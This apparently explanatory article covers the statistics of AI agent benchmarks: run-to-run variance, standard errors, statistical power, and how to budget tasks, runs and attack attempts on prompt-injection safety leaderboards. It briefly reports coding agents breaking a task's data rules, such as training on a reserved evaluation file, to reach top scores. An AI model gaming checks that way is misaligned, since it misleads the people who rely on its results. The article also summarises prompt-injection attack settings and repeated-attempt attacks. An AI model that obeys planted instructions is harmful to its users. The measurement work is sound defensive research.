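The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. Two single runs would usually differ by less than these gaps, which compare the extremes of ten runs. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent would differ by more than two points about a third of the time, which is still enough to reverse many neighbouring places on a leaderboard. Shen and colleagues, whose work Bjarnason and colleagues cite, found a similar median standard deviation of 1.2 points in their experiments on this benchmark.

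Temperature 0 didn't reduce the scatter in any of the six pairs, and the standard deviation was higher in four of them. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but there is no sign that it helps. A safety benchmark that runs each case once at temperature 0 and treats the result as deterministic therefore doesn't measure this variation. It may also be testing an agent that performs differently from the one people use. DeepSWE-preview's solve rate was 11 points lower at temperature 0 in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other, while Devstral-2's hardly changed.

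Bjarnason and colleagues compared transcripts of the same task token by token to find where runs diverge. In nano-agent, half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview rollouts had diverged by the fifth token at the recommended temperature, and by the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were the ninth and the 32nd. Temperature 0 delayed divergence by a few dozen tokens in transcripts that run to many thousands. A model's output becomes part of its later input, so an early difference can affect the choice of tool, the result the tool returns, and all the later steps.

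For example, in one pair of rollouts, Qwen3-32B ran in nano-agent at temperature 0 and was asked to change Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Both rollouts began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th token, one continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first agent guessed which file the class was in and searched only that file. The guess was correct, but the agent put the new code in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. The second agent searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed the tests.

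The example shows how small the difference between success and failure can be on a borderline task, but it can't prove that the change of wording caused the failure, because the rollouts had many later chances to diverge. In a prompt-injection test, a comparable difference might be whether an agent opens the poisoned file first or last. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks because differences have more room to build up, though they tested only one benchmark and could not compare task lengths.

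### How a steady total can hide unsteady cases

Results on individual tasks can change a lot between runs even when the standard deviation of the overall score is only 1.5 points. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were inconsistent on about 37% of tasks.

The total stays steady because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Suppose a benchmark has N cases, the agent gives in to the attack in case i with probability pᵢ, and the rollouts don't influence each other. The variance of the attack success rate between runs is then:

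Variance = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N²

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. A case adds the most to the variance when the attack works half the time, and adds nothing when the attack always or never works.

An agent that always gives in to the same 50 of 100 attack cases scores 50% on every run, so the standard deviation is zero. An agent that gives in half the time on each of the 100 cases also averages 50%, and its standard deviation is only five points, but about half the cases change result between any two runs. A single run is not enough to tell these two agents apart.

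The formula also gives an upper limit on the standard deviation between runs, which is √(m(1 − m)/N) for an average score of m, provided the rollouts are independent. An attack success rate of 20% on the 629 original pairs in AgentDojo can therefore have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, and a builder can calculate this without repeating the run. If repeated runs differ by clearly more than the limit allows, the results of many cases are probably changing together, which suggests a shared cause such as an outage or a changed model.

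The five runs of GLM-5.1 by Podivilov and colleagues show how an average can make scores look steadier than the agent is. Their benchmark has 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude user, which makes 32 test points. The quality index had a standard deviation of just 0.94 out of 100. Coded checks passed in all five runs at 15 of the points and in none at one point. At the other 16 the result changed between runs:

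| Runs passed, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

By the formula above, these counts imply a standard deviation of about six points for the pass rate. The index looks much steadier because it averages the pass rate with five ratings from a language-model judge, so a six-point change in the pass rate moves the index by only one point. Even so, the coded checks accounted for 60.5% of the index's variance. A safety leaderboard that combines several scores into one index will hide variation in the same way.

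Some agents do perform consistently between runs. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. It scored 90.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. That matches the largest standard deviation in the coding experiment, even though this agent was far more consistent. It got the same score on 48 of the 50 tasks in every run, and it passed the other two tasks in four runs and failed both in the remaining run. With only 50 tasks, each is worth two points, so those two failures produced the whole standard deviation. A standard deviation is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tasks.

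Aggarwal and colleagues ran every agent on the same standard virtual machines and retried rollouts that failed for infrastructure reasons, which may partly explain the result. The agent also scored near the top of the scale. It passed 42 tasks every time and never fully passed six others, leaving only two that it passed in some runs but not others. A stronger model's scores may vary less on an old benchmark but just as much on a harder one. For the same reason, attack success rates should vary least for agents that nearly always resist or nearly always give in, and most for those in between.

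### Repeated runs of safety benchmarks

There is less evidence from safety benchmarks. HAL's AgentHarm page, for instance, is based on one run per model. Jin and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and scaffold on SkillSafetyBench but, to limit cost, repeated only GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on 60 of the 155 cases. They chose ten cases from each of six kinds of failure and counted the main evaluation as the first of three runs. The two additional runs took 120 rollouts, while two more runs of the full benchmark for all nine combinations would have taken 2,790.

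In three runs, the attack succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of the 60 cases. The average success rate is 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the overall rate is relatively stable. The results for each kind of failure are less reassuring.

| Kind of failure, ten cases each | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting misleading context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
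| Exceeding its authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Running compromised code | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupting or leaking output | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Leaving unsafe changes behind | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Relying on poisoned knowledge or dependencies | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All 60 cases | 25 | 25 | 29 |

Runs 1 and 2 have the same total, yet at least 12 of the 60 cases must have changed. Attacks aimed at the agent's output succeeded three times as often in run 2, and attacks through poisoned knowledge succeeded a quarter as often. Run 1 alone would suggest that the agent was good at protecting its output and bad at keeping its environment clean, but run 2 weakens both conclusions. A leaderboard with a column for each kind of harm needs more repeated runs than one that shows only a total, because each column has fewer cases. Jin and colleagues recognise this problem for their 30 finer categories, which had two cases each in this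 experiment, and treat those results as observed patterns rather than a precise ranking.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. A measured value of 3.8 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about two points to 6.4, the upper limit for 60 cases at this attack success rate. The other eight combinations may behave differently. In the main evaluation, only 15.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold, so the formula's upper limit is lower for that combination.

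Physical simulations add another kind of variation. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) have models steer an agent through simulated city streets, where traffic and pedestrians keep moving while the model decides what to do. They ran four models on eight difficult routes with three random seeds, which determine where pedestrians and vehicles appear, and kept the routes, prompts and model settings the same. The table shows each model's average number of collisions per rollout and the standard deviation across the three seeds. It also shows each model's average response time from the main experiment, which used more routes and three levels of difficulty.

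| Model | Collisions per rollout | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.9 ± 2.2 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.5 ± 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Inkling | 32.9 ± 10.4 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 55.1 ± 19.3 | 40.4 |

The standard deviation is about a tenth of the average for Sol and Gemini, and about a third for Inkling and DeepSeek. Inkling's average is only 4.4 collisions above Gemini's, well within Inkling's own variation, so testing with one seed could easily reverse their order. A builder who measured Sol's variation and assumed the same for every model would trust the Inkling and DeepSeek scores far too much.

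The two erratic models are also the slowest. They spend longer standing in moving traffic, so chance may affect their results more. Four models are too few to establish this. The experiment also can't separate the effect of traffic from that of token sampling, because both change with every seed. In this benchmark, slow replies from a busy provider could even make a model less safe, because pedestrians would have more time to walk into the agent.

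### Consistency as a score of its own

Variation between runs makes scores less certain, but it is also a property of the agent that a user might want to know about. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured this variation on four science tasks in which a coding agent has to find and operate a specialist program, for example to predict how an RNA molecule folds. They varied the model, the time limit, the information the agent received, how it reasoned, and how firmly the prompt told it to check its work. Each of the 432 resulting configurations attempted every task five times, for a total of 8,640 rollouts.

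Wiedmann and colleagues found that, among rollouts that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration and 46% from differences between configurations. The share from differences between configurations fell to 39% when they also counted rollouts that finished with a trivial score. These percentages describe single rollouts. A leaderboard score averages over many tasks, which removes much of the run-to-run variation, so the percentages do not mean that half of the differences on a leaderboard are noise. They also depend on which configurations a study includes. If the agents were more similar, repetition would account for a larger share of the variance.

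Consistency varied widely between tasks. On a scale where 1 means that an agent's repeated rollouts either all beat a trivial answer or all fail to, the agents scored 0.99 on classifying DNA sequences but 0.73 on estimating the distance of galaxies from images. On the RNA task, 72% of configurations finished in time on some attempts but not on others. Configurations with higher scores tended to vary less.

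Rabanser and colleagues (2026), whose measures are the basis of HAL's reliability dashboard, treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability. Wiedmann and colleagues list the others as robustness, predictability and safety. Repeated runs under fixed conditions measure only consistency. To measure robustness, a tester has to change the conditions, for instance by rewording a request. Predictability concerns whether anyone can tell in advance when the agent will fail. Rabanser and colleagues also found that more capable agents are not automatically more reliable, so testers can't infer consistency from a high capability score.

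An agent that obeys every planted instruction is perfectly consistent but unsafe, so a consistency score is useful only alongside the attack success rate. Suppose two agents each give in to 30% of attacks. If one always gives in on the same 30 cases out of 100, its developer can study those cases and try to fix them. If the other gives in 30% of the time on every case, an attacker who can retry will eventually succeed on any of them.

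## Choosing the number of tasks and runs

A builder with a budget of 500 rollouts per model could run 100 tasks five times each or 500 tasks once each. The better choice depends on what the score should describe. A developer who repeats the same attacks after every update wants to know the agent's unsafe rate (the share of rollouts that the judge marks as unsafe) on exactly those tasks. A company choosing an agent to handle its email will receive different emails from those in the benchmark, so it wants to know how the agent would do on similar tasks. Repeating runs helps the developer a lot but helps the company much less.

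### These tasks or tasks like them

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out how precise a benchmark score is if the tasks are a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. With n tasks and K runs, the variance of the average score is:

Variance = (V + W / K) / n

Each task has its own probability that the agent acts unsafely. V is the variance of these probabilities across tasks, so it is large when the agent nearly always fails some tasks and nearly always passes others. W is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated score and the true value. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of experiments.

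For the benchmark's exact tasks, V drops out because the tasks are no longer treated as a sample, and the variance is W / (K × n). With one run, this equals the previous section's formula for the variance between runs.

Suppose an agent has an average unsafe rate of 30%, with V = 0.12 and W = 0.09. For yes-or-no results, V and W must add up to the average times one minus the average, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

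| Tasks | Runs | Rollouts | Standard error for tasks like these | Standard error for these exact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Running each of the 100 tasks five times instead of once cuts the standard error of the average score on those exact tasks from 3.0 points to 1.3. The standard error for performance on similar tasks falls only from 4.6 to 3.7, and more runs can't bring it below 3.5 because there are still only 100 tasks. Using the same 500 rollouts to run 500 different tasks once each lowers it to 2.0.

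The gap between the two standard errors can be much larger on a small benchmark. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, the web-research benchmark. Its average accuracy was 44.2%. The variances they report imply an interval of about 1.5 points on either side of that average for those exact questions. For similar questions in general, the interval runs from 28.1% to 60.4%, even after 1,664 rollouts.

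Miller's assumption of a random sample is optimistic, because benchmark authors write their tasks, often from a few templates. The larger standard error therefore covers only tasks that the same people might have written in the same way. It leaves out the difference between the benchmark and a company's real inbox, which more tasks from the same authors would not reduce.

### When to buy tasks and when to buy runs

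If B is the total number of rollouts per model, the variance for tasks like these becomes V / n + W / B. Spreading the same rollouts over more tasks lowers V / n and leaves W / B unchanged. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using every available task before repeating any. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. They assume that V is five times W, a higher ratio than any they measured, but with the values in the table above the reduction would still be 66%.

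This advice assumes that new tasks are free. If writing and checking a task costs C, and running it once on the whole leaderboard costs c, the number of runs that gives the most precision for the money is:

K = √(C × W / (c × V))

Suppose a new task costs $200 to write, and the leaderboard has 10 models and 4 attack settings. A 10-step GPT-5 rollout cost 15 cents in the earlier example. At that price, running the task once with every model and setting costs $6, and the formula gives five runs per task. A 40-step rollout costs $1.73, and the formula then gives between one and two. As rollouts get longer and more expensive, more of the budget should therefore go to new tasks rather than repeat runs.

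A builder who adopts an existing benchmark usually can't add tasks, so extra money can only buy more runs. More runs barely improve the estimate for tasks like these once W / K is small compared with V. In the example, W / K is already 0.018 after five runs, while V is 0.12.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W, because doing so can increase V. Suppose an agent answers true-or-false questions in one token, and its probability of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. V is then 1/12. At temperature 0 the agent always gives the likelier answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1, and V triples to 1/4. The variation between runs has become variation between tasks, which repeated runs can't reduce. Lowering the temperature may also change the average score. The case for it is weaker still for agents, since scores in the coding experiments continued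 to vary between runs at temperature 0.

### Estimating the two variances

The builder can estimate V and W from a pilot that runs each task several times. W is the average variance between runs of the same task. V is the variance of the task averages minus W / K, because with only a few runs the averages also differ by chance.

Mustahsan and colleagues combine the two variances into a single number, the intraclass correlation, V / (V + W), which is 0.57 in the example above. A value near 1 means an agent nearly always gets the same result on a given task. They estimate V without subtracting W / K, which makes tasks look more different than they are. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest questions, their intraclass correlation fell from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64. They conclude that the estimate takes 8 to 16 runs to stabilize, and 32 on the hardest questions. Leaving out the subtraction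 would by itself cause a fall from about 0.64 to 0.56, so a builder who includes it can probably use fewer runs.

The ratio can also be misleading about consistency. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o had an intraclass correlation of 0.304 and GPT-5 had 0.629, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as a large gain in consistency. Their figures imply that W was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-4o's results varied less between runs. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% correctly, so its results could not vary much between tasks or between runs. An agent that resists nearly every attack could have a low intraclass correlation for the same reason. V and W are more useful for planning than their ratio.

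### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A leaderboard usually gives every model the same tasks, so a comparison between two models can be more precise than their separate standard errors suggest. Some tasks are dangerous for nearly every agent, and that shared danger cancels out when the builder subtracts one model's result from the other's. Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks once, and A is unsafe on 30 and B on 22:

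| | B unsafe | B safe |
|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 20 | 10 |
| A safe | 2 | 68 |

The models got the same result on 88 tasks, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from the other 12, and A was the unsafe model on 10 of those. If the scores had come from separate sets of tasks, the difference would have a standard error of 6.2 points and could easily be luck.

For a paired comparison, the builder subtracts B's result from A's on each task, divides the variance of these differences by the number of tasks, and takes the square root to get the standard error. With several runs, the same calculation uses each model's average on each task. In this example, the standard error is 3.4 points. The difference between the models is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be luck. Pairing helps less when models fail on different tasks. If both models had been unsafe on only 10 tasks, A alone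 on 20 and B alone on 12, each model's total would be unchanged but the standard error would be 5.6 points.

Pairing needs no extra rollouts, and Miller recommends it wherever possible, but it does need results for each task. If a leaderboard publishes only totals, its readers have to use the larger, unpaired standard error, even if the builder has the data to calculate the smaller one.

### Variants of one scenario

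These formulas all treat each task as a separate piece of evidence, but many safety benchmarks turn a few scenarios into many tasks. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) starts with recordings of agents doing ordinary jobs that involved some risk. In one, the user wants the computer shut down at midnight, but a video editor is still running and work may be lost. Language models then rewrote the recordings, changing one feature at a time, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone could stop it. There are also versions with and without a safe way to do what the user asked. The tested model reads each recording up to the critical moment and writes only its next thought and action.

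The benchmark has 1,249 rows from 152 source recordings, about eight rows per source. A model that ignores the unsaved work in the original will probably ignore it in several variants too, so rows from the same source are not independent. Shang and colleagues allowed for this by drawing sources at random, with replacement, and keeping every row from each one. They did this 10,000 times, recalculating the unsafe rates each time, and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

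Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 26.8% of scenarios with no safe way to comply and in 7.0% of those with one, a difference of 19.8 points (interval 14.3 to 25.6). Treating all 1,249 rows as independent would make the interval too narrow, at about 15.8 to 23.8. For this comparison, the rows give about as much precision as 630 independent ones.

Shang and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 408 matched pairs, comparing each model's results on two versions of the same scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference rose to 26.4 points, so the original difference depended partly on which scenarios had a counterpart. The interval was no narrower, because the matched pairs contain fewer rows. In both analyses, all 20 models were unsafe more often when there was no safe way to comply, and every interval was above zero.

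The size of the correction varies widely between benchmarks. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on several non-agent tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, grouping increased the standard error by only about 10%.

AgentHarm has four versions of every base task, so anyone using it should group the versions together when calculating the standard error. AgentDojo is harder because its 629 original pairs combine 97 user tasks with only 27 attacker goals. If an agent is especially willing to carry out one goal, its score gets worse on every pair with that goal. A score on all 629 pairs may therefore be precise for those pairs but a much weaker guide to how the agent would respond to a new goal. At a minimum, the builder should calculate the standard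 error twice, grouping once by user task and once by attacker goal, and use the larger result. Even that will be rough in the workspace environment, which has six goals.

Repeated runs of one task also form a group. A common mistake is to pool all the runs and calculate the standard error as though each were a new task. For 100 tasks with five runs each, pooling gives a standard error of 2.0 points in the earlier example. The correct figure is 3.7 points when generalizing to similar tasks and 1.3 points when measuring performance on these 100 tasks only. Mustahsan and colleagues print the pooled formula, but their reported intervals are much wider than that formula would give and match the correct calculation for generalizing to similar tasks.

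### How small a difference the leaderboard can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. A builder can calculate it before paying for any runs. For a paired comparison of two models, Miller gives the number of tasks needed as:

n = 7.85 × (D + W₁ / K + W₂ / K) / δ²

δ is the difference the builder wants to detect, written as a proportion, so five points is 0.05. W₁ and W₂ are the two models' run-to-run variances. D is the variance across tasks of the difference between the models' unsafe probabilities, so it is small when both models tend to act unsafely on the same tasks. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally safe, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

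Suppose both models have V = 0.12 and W = 0.09, and their unsafe probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. D is then also 0.12. The table shows the smallest difference, in percentage points, that each design would detect 80% of the time.

| Tasks | Runs | Tasks like these | These exact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
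| 500 | 5 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Detecting a five-point difference on tasks like these would take about 940 tasks with one run each (940 rollouts per model) or 490 tasks with five runs each (2,450 rollouts per model).

In Miller's example, which has no variation between runs, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 tasks, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Correcting an arithmetic error in the example, where the variance of the differences should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, reduces the requirement to about 730 tasks. Many safety benchmarks have far fewer. Under the assumptions in the table, the smallest difference detectable with SkillSafetyBench's 155 cases and one run per model is about 12 points.

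Bjarnason and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for a fixed set of tasks, the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent needs 2 × 7.85 × (s / δ)² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. The table gives their results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiment, again with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Difference to detect | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
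|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At the median standard deviation, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs, or 4,500 rollouts per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs, or 18,000 rollouts. A builder who wants 95% power instead of 80% needs 15 runs to detect a two-point difference. The formula assumes that the builder already knows s, and one or two runs aren't enough to establish it.

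These runs would establish which agent is better at those 500 tasks, but not which is better at fixing software in general. With the D of 0.12 used above, even unlimited runs on 500 tasks could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 4.3 points on similar tasks. For two very similar models, with a correlation of 0.9, the limit would be about 1.9 points.

### Many runs of a single task

A benchmark with only one task can't average out chance across tasks, so it needs more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored each finished program on a million flights the agents had never seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program gives a higher risk to a late flight than to an on-time one. In the main experiment, they combined three scaffolds with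 two models and ran each combination 52 times.

The six averages differed by at most 0.0095, less than the median standard deviation between runs of the same combination (0.0107). When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two scaffolds on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the scaffold with the lower overall average scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

They then estimated how many runs of each agent it would take to detect the differences they had seen. Detecting the effect of switching to a larger model from the same family would take 21 runs. Detecting the difference between scaffolds on the same model would take 39 runs with the larger model and 113 with the smaller one. Each run is a single rollout, so even 113 runs is far fewer than the 4,500 rollouts needed to detect a two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified.

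The figures of 39 and 113 come from one machine-learning task, so they are not general requirements. Each applies to the widest gap among three scaffolds, a gap that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked after seeing the results. Detecting the smaller gaps would take more runs. A builder should decide in advance how large a difference would matter to a reader, and calculate the number of runs from that.

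In 10 of the experiment's 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation. These runs included the seven highest scores. A three-run test would have about a 91% chance of containing no violation, and a safety test that small could miss rare attack successes just as easily.

### Reliability across models

The calculations so far concern one model or a pair. For the leaderboard as a whole, a common measure is reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models. Like the measure that Mustahsan and colleagues use, it is an intraclass correlation, but it compares models instead of tasks. If r is the reliability of a single run, the reliability of an average over k runs is:

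R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, calculated reliability for a capability benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated online shop and is scored on the shop's final net worth. They ran 15 models ten times each. Reliability was 0.626 for one run, 0.893 for five and 0.944 for ten. Going from five runs to ten therefore doubled the cost and reduced the share of variance in average scores due to chance from about 11% to 6%. As a check, they randomly split each model's ten runs into two groups of five and ranked the models in each group. Over 50,000 splits, the rank correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.898, and in 98.7% of splits both rankings had the same three models at the top.

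A leaderboard can be reliable overall while the order of neighbouring models remains uncertain. Overall reliability is high here partly because the chosen models differ widely, with average net worth ranging from $20,856 to $188,488. For the top three alone, the same calculation gives an estimated reliability of zero, because their averages differ by less than run-to-run variation would be expected to produce. Claude Opus 4.8 finished $880 above Opus 4.6, but both had standard deviations of more than $30,000, so detecting a difference that small would take about 24,000 runs of each. Adding weak models to the leaderboard would raise its reliability without making the top models easier to distinguish.

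All 150 runs also took place in the same simulated market, so the reliability of 0.944 applies only to that market. Pan and colleagues note that testing whether the results hold in other markets would require running the models in several. In Miller's formula, the benchmark has one task and ten runs.

### When one run is enough

Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of every HAL cell would cost about $320,000, compared with $40,000 for one run of each. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, eight runs would reduce the smallest detectable difference on the exact tasks from 5.9 points to 2.1. The four HAL benchmarks priced earlier have only 45 to 300 tasks, so their scores probably vary more between runs, and eight runs would give less precise results. When the results are used to estimate performance on similar tasks, eight runs would lower the standard error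 in the 100-task example only from 4.6 points to 3.6.

One run is often enough if the differences that matter are large. At the standard deviations in Bjarnason and colleagues' table, one run of each agent is enough to detect a ten-point difference on those 500 tasks. One run can also be enough for an agent that nearly always resists attacks. If attacks succeed in 2% of 500 independent cases, the standard deviation between runs is at most about 0.6 points.

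A single run is also reasonable when the builder has many different tasks and wants to generalize to similar ones. For this purpose, the builder can calculate the standard error from that run alone as √(m × (1 − m) / n), where m is the average unsafe rate, because the spread of results across tasks already includes both V and W. The builder still has to group tasks that are variants of the same scenario.

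A single run can't show how much of that spread would change on repetition. To estimate this for less than the cost of full repeated runs, a builder can repeat a random sample of tasks for a few models, including one with a middling unsafe rate, since W is usually largest there. Full repeated runs are worth the cost when the benchmark is small and fixed, when readers will compare models only a few points apart, or when the leaderboard has separate columns for each kind of harm. A benchmark with a single long task always needs repeated runs, because one run gives a score but no standard error.

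## Choosing attack settings and the number of attempts

The formulas for tasks and runs apply to one attack setting at a time. A builder who adds another setting has to run every model through the attack cases again, and the new scores may rank the models differently. The builder also has to decide how many times the attacker may try each case, since an attack that fails once may succeed on the tenth attempt.

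### How attack settings multiply the bill

Even a small design can require many rollouts. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a study of prompt injection, tests two models on two tasks, with three versions of the attack text and two ways of formatting it. Running each of the 24 combinations 50 times, in a fresh container each time, takes 1,200 rollouts. A third model would add 600, and a fourth version of the text would add 400. The researchers also read every transcript by hand, which would take 100 hours at five minutes each. Even with 50 runs, the success rate for a single combination can have a standard error of seven percentage points.

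A builder can avoid some of this multiplication by sampling attack settings instead of crossing them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects web pages that contain planted instructions, most of them found on real websites, and sorts the instructions into 24 attack types and 18 places on the page. Testing all 432 combinations on 1,024 pages would take about 442,000 rollouts per model. Each page instead carries one instruction, with its own type and place, so a single pass covers a broad mix. The full set of pages is enough for a good overall score, but each attack type gets only about 43 pages on average, which is too few for a separate column per type.

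Using only one attack is risky because models have different weaknesses. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) ran six standard attacks on AgentDojo, which now has 949 cases. One attack succeeded on 0.53% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.60% against GPT-5 nano. Another succeeded on 23.60% against Gemini and 1.17% against GPT-5 nano. A leaderboard that used only the first of these attacks would rank Gemini as the safer model.

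One solution is to run several attacks on each model and rank it by the most effective one, since a real attacker would choose that attack. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of attacks. The leaderboard's builder can avoid this by using some of the cases to find the most effective attack on each model, then scoring the model against that attack on the rest.

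How an attack reaches the agent also matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports results from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when participants typed them directly to the agent and 27.1% of the time when they were hidden in outside data. The competition used partly different scenarios for the two routes, so the route may not explain the whole gap.

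### One attempt or many

An attack success rate usually describes a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

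If a leaderboard shows attack success rates of 1% and 2% for two agents, the gap between them grows to 18 points after 25 attempts. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 cases per model if the two models' results are unrelated, according to the power calculation in the previous section.

Allowing 25 attempts per case doesn't make the comparison much cheaper. Distinguishing a 22% attack success rate from a 40% one takes only about 107 cases, but at 25 attempts each that is up to 2,700 rollouts. For the same money, we would learn more about attacks in general from 2,300 different cases. Few benchmarks have that many, so repeated attempts are often the only way to use the budget.

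The right number of attempts depends on who will use the leaderboard. A company whose agents read a million emails can estimate how many attacks will succeed by multiplying the success rate per attempt by the number of malicious emails it expects. Someone targeted by a specific attacker needs to know the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, because the attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

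If the number of attempts, k, is too large, every model fails and the leaderboard can't rank them. The organizers of the spring 2025 competition selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attempts, most models were close to 100%. A builder can avoid choosing a single k by publishing the whole curve of results against k. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the share of scenarios that resist the first k attempts, and gives results after 150 attempts as well as after the full budget of 320. The 150-attempt result requires no extra attempts because it comes from the same search.

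Attack scores are comparable only if each attack gets the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of chat models, first gave one attack a single response per request and another up to 25. A follow-up experiment allowed each up to five.

### Why attempts are not independent

The formula for k attempts usually gives too high a figure when a builder puts an average success rate into it, because very different success rates on individual cases can produce the same average. An attack that works 1% of the time on each of 100 cases will succeed at least once on about 22 of them if it gets 25 attempts at each. An attack that always works on one case and never on the other 99 has the same 1% average, but it will succeed on only one case however many attempts it gets. The builder needs to calculate the chance of success for each case separately and then average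 the results.

A US government test shows how large the error can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by NIST's US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo with five attacker goals, such as sending a stranger the user's security code. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. On average, the agent resisted all 25 attempts in about a fifth of cases, whereas at least one attempt would almost certainly have succeeded in every case if each attempt had a 57% chance.

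The same pattern appears in the smaller competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 as a successor to the spring one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. If attempts had been spread evenly over its 37 scenarios and successes had fallen at random, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 (35%) did.

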